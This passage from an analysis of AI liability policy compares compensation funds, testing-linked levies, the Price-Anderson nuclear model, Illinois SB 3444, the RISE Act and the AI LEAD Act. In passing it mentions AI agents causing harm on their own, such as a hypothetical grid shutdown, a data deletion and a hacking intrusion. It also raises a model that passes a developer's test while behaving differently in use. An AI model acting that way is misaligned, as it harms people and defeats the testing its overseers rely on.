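The waiver could also let a careless developer escape liability. If victims take the fund's money and nobody else can sue, no court will examine whether the developer skipped an obvious test. To prevent this, the fund could keep the right to recover its money from a developer at fault. Erdélyi and Erdélyi note that such rights make compensation schemes fairer but slower and more expensive, because someone has to investigate the cause. The victim need not wait for the investigation if the fund pays first.

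The proposal's weakest assumption is that a crisis is very unlikely to exhaust the fund. In 2021 it described such a crisis as "a highly remote possibility in the AI context", and so concluded that there was little need for public money or for collecting more from companies after an accident. That was reasonable when few AI systems acted on their own. Now that the same few models run agents in thousands of companies, a fund built for scattered accidents could run out within hours. Weil and colleagues think catastrophic AI risks may push the limits of what anyone can insure, with damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

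Erdélyi and Erdélyi also want to change negligence law by adding AI's benefit to society, U, to Hand's formula. A developer would then be negligent only if P × L > B + U. This seems a mistake. If a $1 million test would prevent $4 million of harm, the developer should run it even if its model brings society $10 million of benefits, because the test doesn't take those benefits away. Under the new formula, skipping the test would not be negligent, because $4 million is less than $11 million. Any benefit that a precaution would destroy already belongs in B.

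### Flat levies and levies tied to testing

How a fund collects money matters as much as how it pays it out. Suppose ten developers each plan to release an agent like the one in the earlier example, which is expected to cause $10 million of harm unless its developer spends $2.5 million on testing and fixing it. The fund pays all the victims, and developers no longer face lawsuits.

If none of the ten developers tests, the fund's expected claims are $100 million and each developer pays a levy of $10 million. If one developer spends $2.5 million on testing, expected claims fall by $10 million, but a flat levy divides that saving equally among all ten. The developer that tested therefore spends $2.5 million to save $1 million, while the other nine save a combined $9 million without testing.

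If the fund instead charges $10 million for an untested agent and nothing for one that has passed or been fixed, the developer saves $10 million by testing. Any discount above $2.5 million is enough.

A flat levy is less harmful in a small industry. If there were only three developers, one whose testing saved the fund $10 million would get back a third of that, or $3.3 million, through a lower levy, so it would test. This works only if the fund recalculates the levy as expected claims change, because a fixed charge gives even a lone developer no reason to test.

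The fund could also pay victims in full but recover part of the money from the developer whose agent caused the harm. As in the earlier example, testing is worthwhile only if the developer stands to lose more than $25 million, so this remedy gives a small company less incentive to test than a discount does.

Weil and colleagues recommend tying premiums to safety standards and certification, and making insurance mandatory for some AI uses. They compare this with the discounts car insurers give to encourage safe driving. The comparison is a little generous to AI insurance, because car insurers have decades of claims to show which drivers crash. An AI insurer may have to rely on a test that a developer has learned to pass, even though the model behaves differently in use. Insurers could reduce this problem by choosing some tests themselves, keeping them secret and changing them often.

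### The Price-Anderson Act

The United States has combined compulsory insurance with a liability cap for nuclear power since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Private insurers could not cover the liability from a major reactor accident, and companies would not build reactors without protection from it. Congress originally required $60 million of private insurance per reactor, the most that insurers would offer, and promised another $500 million of public money. It capped total liability at $560 million.

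The nuclear industry now funds the layer of coverage that the government once provided. An operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all such reactors in the country, including those not involved, owe up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a surcharge for legal costs. With more than 90 reactors, the two layers total roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, and Congress has promised to consider further compensation but has not set aside money for it.

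Operators also give up several defences after an accident that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission classes as an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". They can't argue that they took reasonable care or that the victim was careless. They can't blame an unforeseeable intervening cause either, and the federal rules expressly count an act of God as one. Victims still have to prove that the accident caused their injuries.

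The commission has never classed an accident this way, and a waiver that is so hard to trigger does little for claimants. It decided that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 did not qualify, so the operator kept its defences. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

An AI version of the Price-Anderson Act, the US nuclear liability law, could require developers to carry insurance, share losses above their coverage and waive the defence that the harm was unforeseeable, in return for a cap on liability. Victims would have a much simpler case, and developers would know the most they could lose. But the pool would be small. If five leading developers each paid $158 million, the contribution set for each reactor, they would raise $790 million, compared with about $15 billion from the nuclear industry. Each developer would have to pay much more, or the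 government would have to promise public money, as it first did for nuclear power.

Under the shared layer, an operator also pays the same for another company's accident however safe its own reactor is. But sharing the costs gives operators a reason to monitor one another. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. AI developers might also monitor one another if they had to pay for each other's accidents, although they would be inspecting direct competitors.

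A cap weakens the incentive to prevent the largest disasters. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost 21.5 trillion yen, then almost $190 billion, including decommissioning and clean-up. The US Price-Anderson Act would cover only a fraction of that. Federal regulation makes up for some of the lost incentive, because nobody may run a commercial reactor without a licence and regular inspections. Capping liability for AI without similar licensing and inspections would help developers but omit much of what protects the public under the nuclear system.

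### Illinois SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, introduced in February 2026, would go further than Price-Anderson by removing liability for some disasters instead of capping it. The bill would protect developers of frontier models, which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing. It covers "critical harm", which means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage.

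The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting with "no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The second category includes the most serious emergent behavior. If an agent shut down a power grid on its own and 200 people died, the developer could avoid liability even if it had been careless.

The thresholds produce an odd result. A careless developer could owe damages if its model killed 99 people, but nothing if it killed 100.

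To qualify for the shield, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a report summarizing its assessments. The shield therefore depends mainly on publishing and avoiding recklessness, and only loosely on testing, because the developer decides what its protocol requires. The protocol needs only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, so a company that plans few tests can meet this requirement by describing those few.

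Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A developer that tests its model, finds a danger and releases it anyway could therefore lose the liability shield, but one that never tested would be hard to call reckless unless it already suspected a danger. This rule is close to one that imposes liability only for known risks, and it gives developers the same incentive not to test.

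The bill also waives the publishing requirements when a developer doesn't reasonably foresee that a model will differ materially in capabilities or risks from one it has already evaluated in a similar way. That would save paperwork on trivial updates. But OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in April 2025 suggests that developers can misjudge which updates are trivial.

OpenAI backed the bill. Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that the company argued this approach reduces the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. It also hoped that state laws would inform a national framework. Haykel sets out a more general argument for immunity, that companies with no lawsuits to fear can be fully open about what they do. SB 3444 secures rather little openness in exchange for immunity, since developers may redact their reports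 to protect trade secrets.

Anthropic opposed the approach, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind is typically legally irrelevant when its activities are highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove here. Gabriel Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in the rules, but Lior's objection doesn't depend on either company's position.

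SB 3444 stalled in the Senate, which extended the bill's deadline several times and sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Legislators passed a different bill that would require large developers to have yearly outside audits from 2028, an outside check that SB 3444 lacked. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that victims could not sue under the bill that passed.

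### The RISE Act

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a narrower federal proposal, the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, in June 2025. It would make developers immune from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor, uses the product to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish a model card, which describes the model, and a specification of how it should behave, and keep both up to date.

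According to Particle.news' *Lummis Introduces RISE Act to Shield AI Developers From Lawsuits*, the model card must include performance figures and known limitations, and the developer must update it within 30 days of finding a significant way the model fails. The act's liability shield doesn't cover recklessness or fraud. Developers would have to publish more about testing than under SB 3444, but they could reduce what they have to disclose by looking less hard for failures.

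Senator Lummis denied that her bill was "blanket immunity" and argued that disclosure would let professionals choose their tools wisely (Office of Senator Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). That argument is fair for failures a professional can catch, as when a lawyer looks up a citation an AI has given her. But a radiologist can't inspect a model's weights, and may not notice a tumour that the software failed to mark. Making her solely responsible would put the cost on someone who can't fix the model.

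AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no cosponsors for the bill and no action after its introduction.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would move the law in the opposite direction by treating AI systems as products and letting people sue developers in federal court. Its definition of a product's "design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", so a developer could no longer argue that emergent behavior falls outside the design because nobody wrote it.

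Developers are still not liable for every unexpected harm. A person who claims the design was careless must show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A person who claims a warning was missing must prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it from the science of the time. This is harder for claimants than the rule in *Feldman*, which put the burden of proof on the manufacturer.

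The bill also creates a separate strict liability claim for products in an unreasonably dangerous condition, which applies even if the developer "exercised all possible care". The bill states the alternative-design requirement for the carelessness claim but not for this one. Claimants would argue that they don't have to meet it, and courts would have to decide what "defective condition" means for a model that works as trained.

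The bill counts financial loss as harm, so it would help some victims whom current law does not cover. The traveller left without a rental car after the PocketOS deletion could try to claim. PocketOS itself might not be able to, because the bill lists individuals and attorneys general as those who may sue, but not companies, even though the relevant section's heading mentions harm to businesses. Developers could not rely on contract terms that unreasonably limit their liability. If a developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the claimant could recover from the business that deployed the AI.

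Testing or publishing would not shield a developer from liability under the bill. The bill counts testing as part of a product's design, so a claimant could base a claim directly on careless testing. If another law required a particular safety test and the product did not comply, a court would have to treat the product as defective for the risks that law addressed. Passing the test would count in the developer's favour but would not settle the case.

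In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, Durbin argued that letting victims sue would force companies to develop products "with safety in mind". Erdélyi and Erdélyi, writing before the bill, objected that blanket strict liability would stifle innovation. Their objection applies only partly to the bill, because most of it requires carelessness or a defect for liability.

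A better objection is that the bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even over earlier harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* describes this as raising concerns about due process and fairness. Liability for past accidents also can't encourage companies to test their models before those accidents happen. Insurers would face claims for which they had never charged a premium.

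Two more cosponsors joined the AI LEAD Act in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *S2937*, but the bill was still at the introduction stage in August. It would leave states free to adopt stronger protections, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*.

### Proposals after the summer of 2026

In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model state bill that would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which is almost the reverse of SB 3444. The institute argues that victims can't prove negligence or a defect when only a few laboratories have access to the evidence, and that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that can't test or fix the model.

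A US Senate draft bill from September would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Depending on its wording, the override could remove state claims that now help victims. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, with civil and criminal penalties (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

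Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing bills on liability and on independent testing of advanced systems, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Independent test results would give insurers a better basis for setting premiums than developers' own claims. Insurers would also need companies to remain liable, because a company that can't be sued has little reason to buy liability insurance, even with a large discount for testing.
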